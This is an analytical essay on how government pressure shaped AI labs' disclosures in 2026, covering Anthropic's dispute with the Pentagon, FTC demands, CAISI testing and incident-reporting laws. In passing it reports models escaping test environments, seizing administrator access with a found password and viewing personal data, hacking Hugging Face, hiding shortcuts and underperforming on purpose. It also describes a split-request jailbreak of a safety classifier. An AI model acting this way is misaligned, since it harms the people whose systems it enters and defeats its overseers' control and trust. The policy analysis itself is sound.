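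That warning applies to more than these two limits. Every lab trains its models to refuse customers some things the models could do. If good motives are no defence, a future defence secretary could treat a safeguard against biological weapons the same way, provided they could plausibly connect it to a national security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

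### Speech or refusal?

The two courts agree more about the statutes than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts mainly disagree about whether the Pentagon acted because of what Anthropic said or because the company refused a contract term.

The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and the threat depended on whether Anthropic accepted the term, not on whether it kept quiet. Had Anthropic signed on 25 February, Hegseth would probably not have designated it that week. Even that is uncertain, because the government later argued that Anthropic might alter a future model regardless of the contract.

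The scale of the punishment supports Lin. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term might explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why a military supplier could not buy it for unrelated work. The refusal probably triggered the dispute, and anger at Anthropic's publicity probably made the response so broad. If so, each court was closer to the truth about the measures it reviewed, since the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

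Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government said it would appeal against Lin's August judgment, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Its earlier appeal against the March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

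### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic kept both limits, so the ultimatum failed in its immediate aim. Few safety commitments by an AI lab have better evidence of durability, because Anthropic kept this one even when it expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Three months of quiet negotiation by email did more to loosen Anthropic's limits than the public threat that followed. In that time, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its other restrictions on military use, though some of these may have served little purpose for a military customer.

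The threat may have had more effect on other companies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not require that, but a cautious contractor may do so anyway. Another lab that saw this would have good reason to raise its objections privately or not at all.

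### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the orders against Anthropic, Huamani reports. By 9 March, Pentagon officials had said that models from OpenAI and xAI could also run on classified systems, according to Allyn.

Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so if the Pentagon followed its own rule, OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and the Pentagon also described a "safety layer" in their deal. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and much of what they had said about it "straight up lies". He wrote the memo on the day a rival took over work that Anthropic had just lost, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

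Anthropic's contractual limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. A software layer that blocks requests can work without the customer's cooperation, but only if the lab controls it and sets it to block the right things. If OpenAI's layer would ever block a request that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much the same kind of limit that it punished Anthropic for. If not, the layer might catch mistakes and illegal requests, but it would not replace the two limits that Anthropic defended.

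Hegseth's remarks on 24 February point to the second possibility. He told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns with the Pentagon and "would never hold any veto power" over it. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so some people at those companies evidently shared the concerns.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

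In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, a promise to stop work on any model it could not make safe enough, even if its competitors carried on. Hegseth's ultimatum came the same month, so it is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic was trying to placate the government.

There is little evidence that the Pentagon's pressure affected Anthropic's pause commitment. The Pentagon was asking for fewer limits on how it could use Claude, whereas the commitment concerned which models Anthropic would build. Lin's detailed account of the emails, the February meeting and Michael's memo contains no demand about pausing. Hegseth had also told Anthropic exactly how to avoid the designation, and the company refused. If it had wanted to appease the Pentagon, it would more likely have agreed to what officials were asking for.

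Competition is a more plausible cause. A lab that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, while the public still faces the risk from the rivals' models. The government may have added to this problem indirectly, because its opposition to AI regulation makes a law requiring every lab to pause together less likely. But that would be an effect of its general policy, not of pressure on Anthropic. An internal message like the one at Facebook about having "bigger fish" to fry with the White House would be much better evidence of jawboning than the coincidence of dates.

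## What labs write down when officials are watching

A lab's own documents can hurt it in court, as Michael's memo hurt the Pentagon. Government pressure makes labs write more, because officials want to see test results and procedures. It also gives employees a reason not to put their worries in writing, because somebody could later demand the document, leak it or quote it against the company.

These effects apply to different kinds of document. A lab writes a safety framework or a system card for outsiders, and its lawyers can review every line. An engineer writes a message about an unreliable safeguard for colleagues, often in a hurry, and that message may be the first sign of a problem. Pressure could therefore lengthen a lab's official documents while its staff write down less internally, and an outsider who saw only the official documents would think the lab had become more careful.

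### Documents written for officials

Pressure produces some valuable documents. Anthropic would probably not have published its comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models if the government had not forced the model off the market. That comparison is the best public evidence of how serious the Amazon jailbreak was, although Anthropic chose which tests to publish. Writing for officials can also teach a lab something, because the lab has to measure how often a classifier fails before it can report the figure.

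A legal duty to disclose can bring out less flattering material. In October 2026 Anthropic published the filing that US securities law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its risk section ran to about 94 pages, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. It also described four models that had escaped from test environments, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data.

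Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed. Anthropic had already reported four cases of this kind by late September, so the filing may have added details rather than new incidents. Still, investors can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of such a filing, which gives the company a stronger reason to be frank than the wish to please a task force.

### The FTC's demands

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that had begun that summer. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards,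 along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

The FTC has no general power over AI safety, but it can investigate business practices that may treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. A company that advertises a safeguard as reliable while its engineers tell each other that it fails may have deceived its customers. To prove that, investigators would compare the advertisement with the engineers' messages, so a candid internal note could be more useful to them than anything the company has published.

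On 26 October the FTC also sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies, whom they did not name, had received similar demands, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC planned to send more demands to outside AI organisations. If those organisations include groups that test models, a lab cannot assume that a bad result is better protected from the FTC in a tester's files than in its own.

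OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the first reports carried no statement from Anthropic. In its share filing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also listed lawsuits it might face over harm from its models, including claims that it had failed to warn people. Such claims often depend on what a company knew and when, and a dated internal report is the obvious way to prove that.

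The FTC's demands are formal and follow real incidents. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies in October to report incidents immediately. A lab that writes a full account of an incident for the task force is writing for someone whose agency is gathering evidence for possible lawsuits against labs.

### One flaw and three ways to report it

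Suppose an engineer discovers, ten days before a release, that users can get past a safety classifier by splitting a harmful request into several innocent-looking parts. The trick works about one time in twenty, and the answers would be only moderately useful to a criminal. The engineer doesn't think the lab should delay the launch, but wants someone to fix the flaw within two months.

The engineer could write a two-page report with the prompts, the success rate and the proposed deadline. Anyone on the safety team could then repeat the test after the repair, and the team building the next model could check for the same weakness. But if the lab missed the deadline and someone got hurt, the report would prove that the lab had known about the flaw. A lawyer could quote the success rate and leave out the engineer's judgment that the flaw was moderate. Other engineers who saw this happen would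 then write vaguer reports, which would make later safety work harder.

Reporting a flaw to the head of safety by phone would take five minutes and leave no document to subpoena, although investigators could still question both people under oath. Suppose the head of safety promises a repair and changes jobs three weeks later. Nobody else has the prompts or the success rate, so nobody can tell whether a retrained classifier is any better. If an official later asks why the lab released the model, the lab also cannot show that anyone examined the flaw and had a good reason to go ahead.

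The engineer's last option is to send a memo through the lab's lawyers. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, think it would probably cover tests that a lawyer directs to advise on legal compliance, though they knew of no court ruling on the point. Copying a lawyer into ordinary product testing isn't enough to make it privileged. They recommend separate teams for legal and business testing, following the example of the retailer Target, which ran two parallel investigations after a data breach.

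The engineer may already be too late, because the testing came before any lawyer was involved. KJK's *Confidentiality, Privilege and Work Product* (2026) describes a federal ruling on a related protection for material prepared for litigation. The court held that a client who had produced documents with a public AI tool did not protect them by passing them to a lawyer. An engineer who had asked a chatbot to assess the flaw might have created an unprotected record without realizing it.

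Even if the lawyers do everything right, the memo is much less useful than the report. Only employees who need it for the legal problem should read it, which may exclude the team building the next model. Showing it to CAISI could forfeit the privilege for other documents as well as the memo. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* cites a 2023 case in which a company lost protection for a full forensic report by disclosing a short one. Eichen and colleagues therefore advise that the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing from such testing, or as little as possible.

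Even with these sacrifices, the lab may fail to keep its report privileged. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* warns that courts do not reliably protect forensic reports and that privilege never covers the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers could still ask the engineer under oath whether the classifier had failed.

For a flaw like this, a written report is best for safety, and probably best for the lab too if it fixes the flaw on time. The report is mainly a risk to a company that knows about a problem and does nothing. But the engineer has to decide whether to write it before knowing if the lab will act.

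### Breach reports that nobody wrote

The best evidence that fear of disclosure leads organisations to write less down comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. Lawyers often ran a company's whole response to an attack, partly to keep documents out of later lawsuits. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers had directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

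These lawyers often told investigators not to recommend better defences, and restricted who inside the company could read the findings. They frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, and increasingly asked investigators not to write a final report. One investigator recalled a corporate lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

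Some law firms give this advice openly. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes one that suggested clients consider not producing an investigative report, or keep recommendations separate from findings. Lawyers also intervened before anything had gone wrong, which is closer to the engineer's situation. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some admitted trying to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels.

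The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers did, since few would invent such an unflattering account of their own work. Several of the same researchers contributed to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the results. The evidence about consequences is weaker. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices "may impair" a company's ability to learn from an attack, but interviews cannot show how often companies without a report were attacked again. The lawyers were also more worried about lawsuits than about regulators.

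### Whether AI labs write less

There is no direct evidence that AI labs write less because officials are watching. Nobody has published a comparison of a lab's internal reports before and after a subpoena. The closest source is the article by Eichen and colleagues, who say that thorough testing leaves a "considerable paper trail" and that companies have a reason not to create one. They were giving legal advice, not describing what any lab had done. They wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, well before the FTC's demands.

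Labs probably could not avoid written records as thoroughly as the companies in the cybersecurity research did. They cannot train a safety classifier through conversation alone, and every test produces scores and logs, whatever the lawyers prefer. A lab under investigation also cannot lawfully destroy the relevant records it already has. Engineers are more likely to stop writing down that a score is worrying and what they propose to do about it. Lawyers kept the same kind of material out of breach reports by telling investigators not to make recommendations.

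A fall in the number of reports would be hard to interpret. After its models escaped, Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments. Fewer tests produce fewer results to report, but the company apparently wanted to prevent more accidents rather than avoid creating records.

### Audit privilege and smaller penalties

Environmental regulators faced this problem decades earlier. Suppose a factory checks its own pipes and finds a leak that no inspector would have noticed. A prosecutor can then learn from its audit report where the leak is and which manager knew about it. A factory that never checked has no such report, so the law can treat a company that looks for leaks worse than one that doesn't.

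Companies made this complaint at a public meeting that the EPA held in July 1994, where the crowd overflowed the ballroom of one of Washington's largest hotels (Banks 1996, *EPA's New Enforcement Policy*). By early 1996, fourteen states had passed laws to protect companies that audited themselves. Some laws created an audit privilege, which lets a company withhold an audit report from opponents, and some gave immunity from penalties for violations that a company disclosed voluntarily. The EPA strongly opposed audit privilege and promised closer federal scrutiny in states that adopted it.

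The EPA preferred to reduce penalties, which it did in the Audit Policy of December 1995, later studied by Short and Toffel. One part of an EPA penalty recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity component", reflects how serious the violation was. A company that met nine conditions would not pay the gravity component. If it met all of them except the first, which required it to have found the violation through an audit or another systematic procedure, it would pay a quarter of it.

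Suppose a factory saved $40,000 by breaking a rule and the gravity component is $100,000, so it would normally pay $140,000. If it found the violation through a proper audit and met the other conditions, it would pay $40,000. If it found the violation by chance, it would pay $65,000. The audit saves the factory $25,000 even though it produced the evidence. The EPA also repeated an earlier pledge not to start investigations by asking for audit reports.

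These remedies affect the written record differently. Audit privilege makes it safer to write a report but harder for anyone else to learn from it. The EPA's policy encouraged companies to keep records, because a company that relied on its own compliance system to get a lower penalty had to document fully how that system worked. The EPA's approach suits AI better, since one lab's flaw may exist in another lab's model. But an agency can reduce only its own penalties, so a lab would still have to worry about customers and state attorneys general. Schwarcz and colleagues propose combining the two ideas for cyberattacks. Companies would get confidentiality without having to involve lawyers, but would have to disclose specified evidence about what happened.

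Penalty reductions may also attract reports of less serious violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations companies had disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern a company's reporting duties than its emissions.

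Some difference was bound to appear, because the policy excluded violations that had caused serious harm and the EPA's inspectors had good reason to pursue the worst cases they could find. Companies may also have reported paperwork errors while keeping quiet about serious pollution, but the comparison cannot show how many serious violations they discovered and hid. It does show that a large number of disclosures is poor evidence that a regulator is hearing about the important problems.

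### The government's own records

Officials can avoid written records as easily as labs can. When an official phones a company to ask for a change, a16z points out, there is no paper trail. The best-documented cases of jawboning are those in which a court or a congressional committee later obtained written records, such as Facebook's emails and Michael's memo. An official who has read about those cases has good reason to phone rather than write.

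The public record of the government's dealings with labs over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 is much thinner. The government has published neither the June letter nor the testing framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, unnamed sources and a few answers to Congress. A dated email might have shown whether Anthropic dismissed officials' concerns about Fable.

Without a record of the request, outsiders also can't tell whether the pressure worked. Suppose an official phones a lab and asks for four changes to a model. The lab makes the easiest one and announces that it has responded to the government's concerns. This looks like complete success to anyone who doesn't know about the other three. When the official leaves office, a successor may find no record of what the lab promised, and the lab can quietly abandon the promise.

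A letter with instructions for a jailbreak should stay private while the jailbreak still works. But officials could publish the date of the request, its legal basis if it has one, and the general change they want, then add the technical details once the lab has fixed the problem. The JAWBONE Act's disclosure portal would do part of this, but only for communications about expression. Labs could also publish their own lists of official requests, as Google publishes figures on government demands for its users' data.

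## What labs tell regulators

A lab usually learns about a flaw in its model before any official does. If it tells the government, it may earn some trust and get help fixing the flaw. But it may also face an investigation, a delayed launch, or an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market.

### The price of coming forward

Suppose a lab expects reporting a flaw to cost it $20 million in delays and extra work. If it stays silent and officials find out anyway, it expects to lose $100 million. When the chance of discovery is one in ten, silence costs $10 million on average, so a lab that cares only about money will say nothing. The same lab will report the flaw if the chance is three in ten, because the average cost of silence rises to $30 million.

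Officials can therefore get more reports by finding more flaws themselves, punishing concealment more severely, or treating companies that come forward more leniently. Informal pressure can make a lab more or less likely to report. Close attention from officials makes discovery more likely, but officials who answer bad news with threats also give the lab more to lose by reporting it. If the lab expects an honest report to cost $40 million, it will keep quiet even when the chance of discovery is three in ten.

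### Which companies report themselves

The best evidence on self-policing, in which a company looks for its own violations and reports them to the regulator, again comes from the EPA's Audit Policy. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection or a prosecution. They were also more likely to do so if they were given immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both results make sense, since an inspection makes discovery seem more likely and immunity reduces the penalty for disclosing.

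The EPA sometimes explicitly linked self-reporting to inspections. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a letter inviting small steel mills to report their violations before regulators "begin increased inspections". The letter was a threat, but mills that received it knew what the EPA wanted and roughly what they would get in return.

A 2006 study in *Criminology* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to use the Audit Policy. It compared 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA caught breaking environmental law in the same period. The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Regulators tend to catch the companies they are watching, so the second group had probably been inspected often too. The comparison therefore cannot easily show how inspections affect a company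 that regulators would otherwise have left alone.

Evidence from corporate financial reporting gives less support to enforcement. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily corrected past earnings reports after wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do this under informal social pressure from others in their industry and less likely under formal sanctions from regulators.

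The difference may depend on who learns of the disclosure. A factory that writes to the EPA is dealing mainly with one agency that has promised to reduce its penalty, while a company that corrects its earnings is also admitting the error to investors, who have made no such promise. Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019) describes research on companies under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, between 2002 and 2005. Those that disclosed the investigation saw their share prices fall and often fired their chief executives, even if the regulator never found them guilty. Some may have disclosed because the case looked serious, but a lab about to sell shares would still notice the pattern.

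### Whether the companies that report behave better

Officials have good reason to go easier on a company that reports itself if the report is a sign of honest management. It might be, because a company with a lot to hide takes a risk by attracting attention. Signing a pledge carries much less risk, so it reveals less about the company.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this on 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had reported violations under the Audit Policy. They matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years, then compared the two groups over the next five years. To measure conduct, they counted toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank.

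| Facilities that reported themselves | Toxic releases outside normal operations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Citation in the past two years or the year of reporting | 7% fewer, which could be chance | No detectable change |

These differences are relative to similar facilities that did not report themselves. Among all self-reporting facilities, the fall is about 0.35 releases a year, from an average of 1.7.

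The improvement among facilities with clean records is fairly convincing. Companies report these releases themselves, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting rather than fewer spills. But a company that had begun auditing itself properly would normally find more spills, which would raise the figure. A harder problem is that a new environmental manager might both report old violations and fix the tanks, so the report would be a sign of reform but not its cause.

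Toffel and Short's other finding, that reporting did not predict improvement at facilities with bad records, is less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between facilities with clean and bad records about 6 times in 100, which falls just short of the usual standard. The abstract of the published version (Toffel and Short 2011) says that companies that disclosed violations improved, without limiting this to companies with clean records. An official can reasonably treat a report from a company with a bad record as weaker evidence of reform, but not as worthless.

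Regulators disagreed about how to interpret a company's report of its own violation. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see such a report as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. On average, facilities with clean records still got fewer inspections after reporting.

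A lab cannot rely on an average like that. Thousands of factories had dealt with the EPA before, and their managers could ask one another about it. Only a few labs have brought serious bad news to the federal government, and the best-known case ended in a shutdown. Officials also lack the long compliance records they would need to tell careful labs from careless ones.

### How pilots report their mistakes

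In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood when they could safely descend and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain in much the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots. Several rules protect a pilot who files a report:

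- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the report.
- The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.
- If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will still normally waive the penalty. The pilot must have reported within ten days, made an honest mistake, and had no violation in the past five years.

The last rule makes reporting a kind of insurance. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace does not know whether a controller noticed, and filing a report takes only a few minutes.

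The programme is popular with pilots, but its effect on safety is harder to measure. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by the US government's audit office that, almost thirty years after the programme began, neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for evaluating it. The voluntary reports also cannot show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many pilots made it and did not report it.

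Anonymity would work poorly for labs because only a few companies could have sent a report describing a new model's unusual skill at hacking, whereas hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States. The limit on punishment would transfer better, because officials can promise not to use a report against a lab even if they know who sent it. That promise would need to exclude serious harm and deliberate wrongdoing, as the FAA's does.

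The promise would also have to bind several agencies, whereas the FAA alone controls the penalty that pilots fear most.

### What labs share with CAISI

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a body with which labs share confidential information. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. At the time, according to Axios, an order from President Biden also required companies to share their safety test results with the government, including whether anyone could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. President Trump scrapped that requirement, which left the agreements as the main way for labs to share such information with the government.

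CAISI renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. Labs frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Some testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

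A lab discloses a lot when it hands over a model without its safeguards. Testers can see what the model is able to do, which is roughly what a criminal would get from a perfect jailbreak, and the lab cannot edit the results as it could edit a report. This kind of test can't measure how well the safeguards work, so CAISI also needs the finished version. It needs the lab to say where to look as well, because a few government testers with a model for several weeks are unlikely to find everything that the lab's engineers found in months of training it.

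CAISI has few people and little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, less than the $15 million operating budget Axios reported in July. Its British counterpart receives about eight times as much. A CAISI director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

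The more serious obstacle to candour is that the information might be passed on to other officials. NASA can keep what pilots tell it confidential because it is separate from the FAA, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that restricted Fable 5. The bureau's head has already pointed to CAISI when asked about the analysis behind that restriction, so a lab's lawyers could conclude that anything the lab shows CAISI's testers may reach the officials who control exports.

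Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, the change probably makes things worse for a lab deciding what to disclose, because the White House has so many other dealings with the company.

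Secrecy adds to labs' uncertainty about how officials will react. In September, the administration agreed to a deal with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The EPA published nine conditions for leniency, so a factory manager could work out the likely penalty before contacting the agency. A lab has no such list and has to guess from how officials reacted last time.

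### Testers and business partners after June 2026

Last time, White House officials heard about the jailbreak from the chief executive of Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so the shutdown hurt Amazon too, and nothing suggests that it had asked for one. The case shows other companies that they lose control of what happens next once they report a flaw to officials. Anthropic had 90 minutes to repair Fable or withdraw it, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software often gives the manufacturer 90 days to repair it before publishing the details.

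A hypothetical testing firm has twelve employees and earns most of its income from three labs. It finds a way past a new model's safeguards that works on simple tasks but probably not on dangerous ones. Before June 2026, the firm might have told the lab and mentioned the result to a contact at CAISI, in case other models had the same weakness. Now it has to consider that an official could mistake a moderate problem for an emergency. The lab could then lose weeks of sales, and all three labs might prefer a more discreet tester next time.

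The firm may therefore tell only the lab. That would be enough for that lab if it fixed the flaw, but other labs would not hear of it. United's warning failed to save the airliner in 1974 for the same reason. A lab could also protect itself in advance by forbidding testers to speak to officials without permission, or by giving outsiders less access.

Some testers may instead learn that if the lab ignores them, calling officials in Washington can get its attention within a day. This is useful when the danger is real, but it also gives testers a reason to exaggerate their findings.

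No published evidence yet shows that testers or partners have started sharing less. Anthropic's response suggests the opposite, since it opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and promised to tell officials about significant ones. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common severity scale might have prevented the export controls. Such a scale would also help testers, who would have less reason to worry about officials reading a finding if they could give it a low score.

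### Bad news that labs published anyway

In the autumn of 2026, leading labs kept publishing findings that embarrassed them. They described models that had broken into other organisations' systems, taken shortcuts without mentioning them, or done worse work than they were capable of. Some reports included measurements that no outsider could have made. If the events of June had frightened labs into general silence, they would probably have withheld findings like these.

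Publishing a failure differs from telling an official about it early, because a lab that publishes can wait until it understands the problem, describe the fix alongside the failure, and choose the date. When a model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may also notice, so the lab may only be choosing whether to announce it first. Many of the published findings also concerned research or training, and were likely to draw criticism rather than an order to stop selling a product.

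The harder case is a serious, unfixed flaw that only the lab knows about, in a model that is already earning money. Public reports contain little about how labs handle such flaws, because a lab that kept quiet would leave no public record. The pressure of 2026 does not seem to have stopped labs from publishing uncomfortable research, but its effect on early private warnings to regulators is unknown.

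### Reporting duties in California and New York

State laws have begun to require some of these disclosures. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers of advanced models must publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
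| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

For a lab covered by both laws, New York's deadline will usually come first. If the lab discovers an incident on 1 March 2027, it will have to tell New York by 4 March, twelve days before its report is due in California. A lab can describe what happened within three days but can seldom find the cause that quickly, so the first reports may lack detail, and officials should expect corrections.

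The fines alone are too small to change a lab's choice. In the earlier example, where a lab expected to lose $100 million if officials discovered a hidden flaw, a $1 million fine raises the average cost of silence from $10 million to $10.1 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections could matter more. The law forbids labs to retaliate against employees working on these risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If these protections make discovery three times as likely, the average cost of silence rises to about $30 million, and reporting becomes cheaper.

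A legal duty to report also removes some of the stigma. A lab that voluntarily reports an accident looks worse than a rival that had the same accident and said nothing. If every lab must report, one that never does begins to look suspicious. However, a compelled report gives officials weaker evidence of honest management than a voluntary one.

California also gives labs some confidentiality by exempting incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. But the state may pass the reports to the federal government, and SB 53, unlike EPA policy, does not reduce the penalty for a lab that reports its own violation. A lab that fears the federal government therefore has some reason to be wary of reporting to California too.

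Members of the public can also report incidents to California, so outside testers can make a report without going through the White House. But the protection from retaliation covers employees and would not stop a lab from dropping the twelve-person testing firm.

The biggest limitation is how SB 53 defines an incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The Amazon jailbreak would almost certainly not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived Anthropic. Some of the break-ins that labs disclosed in 2026 might not have qualified either. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which could reveal some problems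 sooner. But a lab that finds a weak safeguard in a product before anyone has exploited it can usually still choose whether to tell the state.

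## Unequal treatment of competitors

A lab deciding whether to tell officials about a flaw will look at how they treated competitors with similar problems. In 2025 and 2026, it would have found little consistency. Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models because of a jailbreak. Months earlier, federal agencies kept adopting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it called itself "MechaHitler" and then produced sexualised images of real people.

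Selective enforcement means using government power against one company but not against others whose conduct is similar. From outside, it can look the same as the ordinary priority-setting that every agency has to do. An agency with evidence against five labs but only enough lawyers for two investigations must leave three labs alone. That is legitimate if it chooses the two for reasons connected with the harm, such as how many people were hurt or whether the company had ignored a warning, but it is selective enforcement if the agency chooses a lab because its chief executive criticised the president.

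Officials seldom publish their reasons, so outsiders have to infer them. Useful evidence includes whether officials stated a criterion before they knew which company it would affect, and whether they applied it to the next company that met it. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models in June 2026. It suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, the remedy, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

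### Five companies compared

| Company | What was found | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Fable offline until 1 July |
| Anthropic | Test models that entered other organisations' systems and filed visa applications, 2026 | FTC; Super Intelligence Force | Demands for documents and testimony; an instruction to all labs to report incidents |
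| OpenAI | "Mythos-like" abilities in GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House | 13 days of release to approved customers only |
| OpenAI | Models that hacked Hugging Face, 2026 | FTC | Demand for documents |
| xAI | Antisemitic posts by Grok, July 2025 | No known federal penalty | Federal agencies adopted Grok |
| xAI | Sexualised images made with Grok, from December 2025 | Foreign governments; three US states | Temporary bans, investigations and lawsuits |
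| Google and Meta | Models that went beyond the limits of a test, 2026 | No known action against either company alone | Both signed the White House Accord |
| Google and Meta | Chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism, 2025 | Missouri's attorney general | Threatening letters, but no lawsuit |

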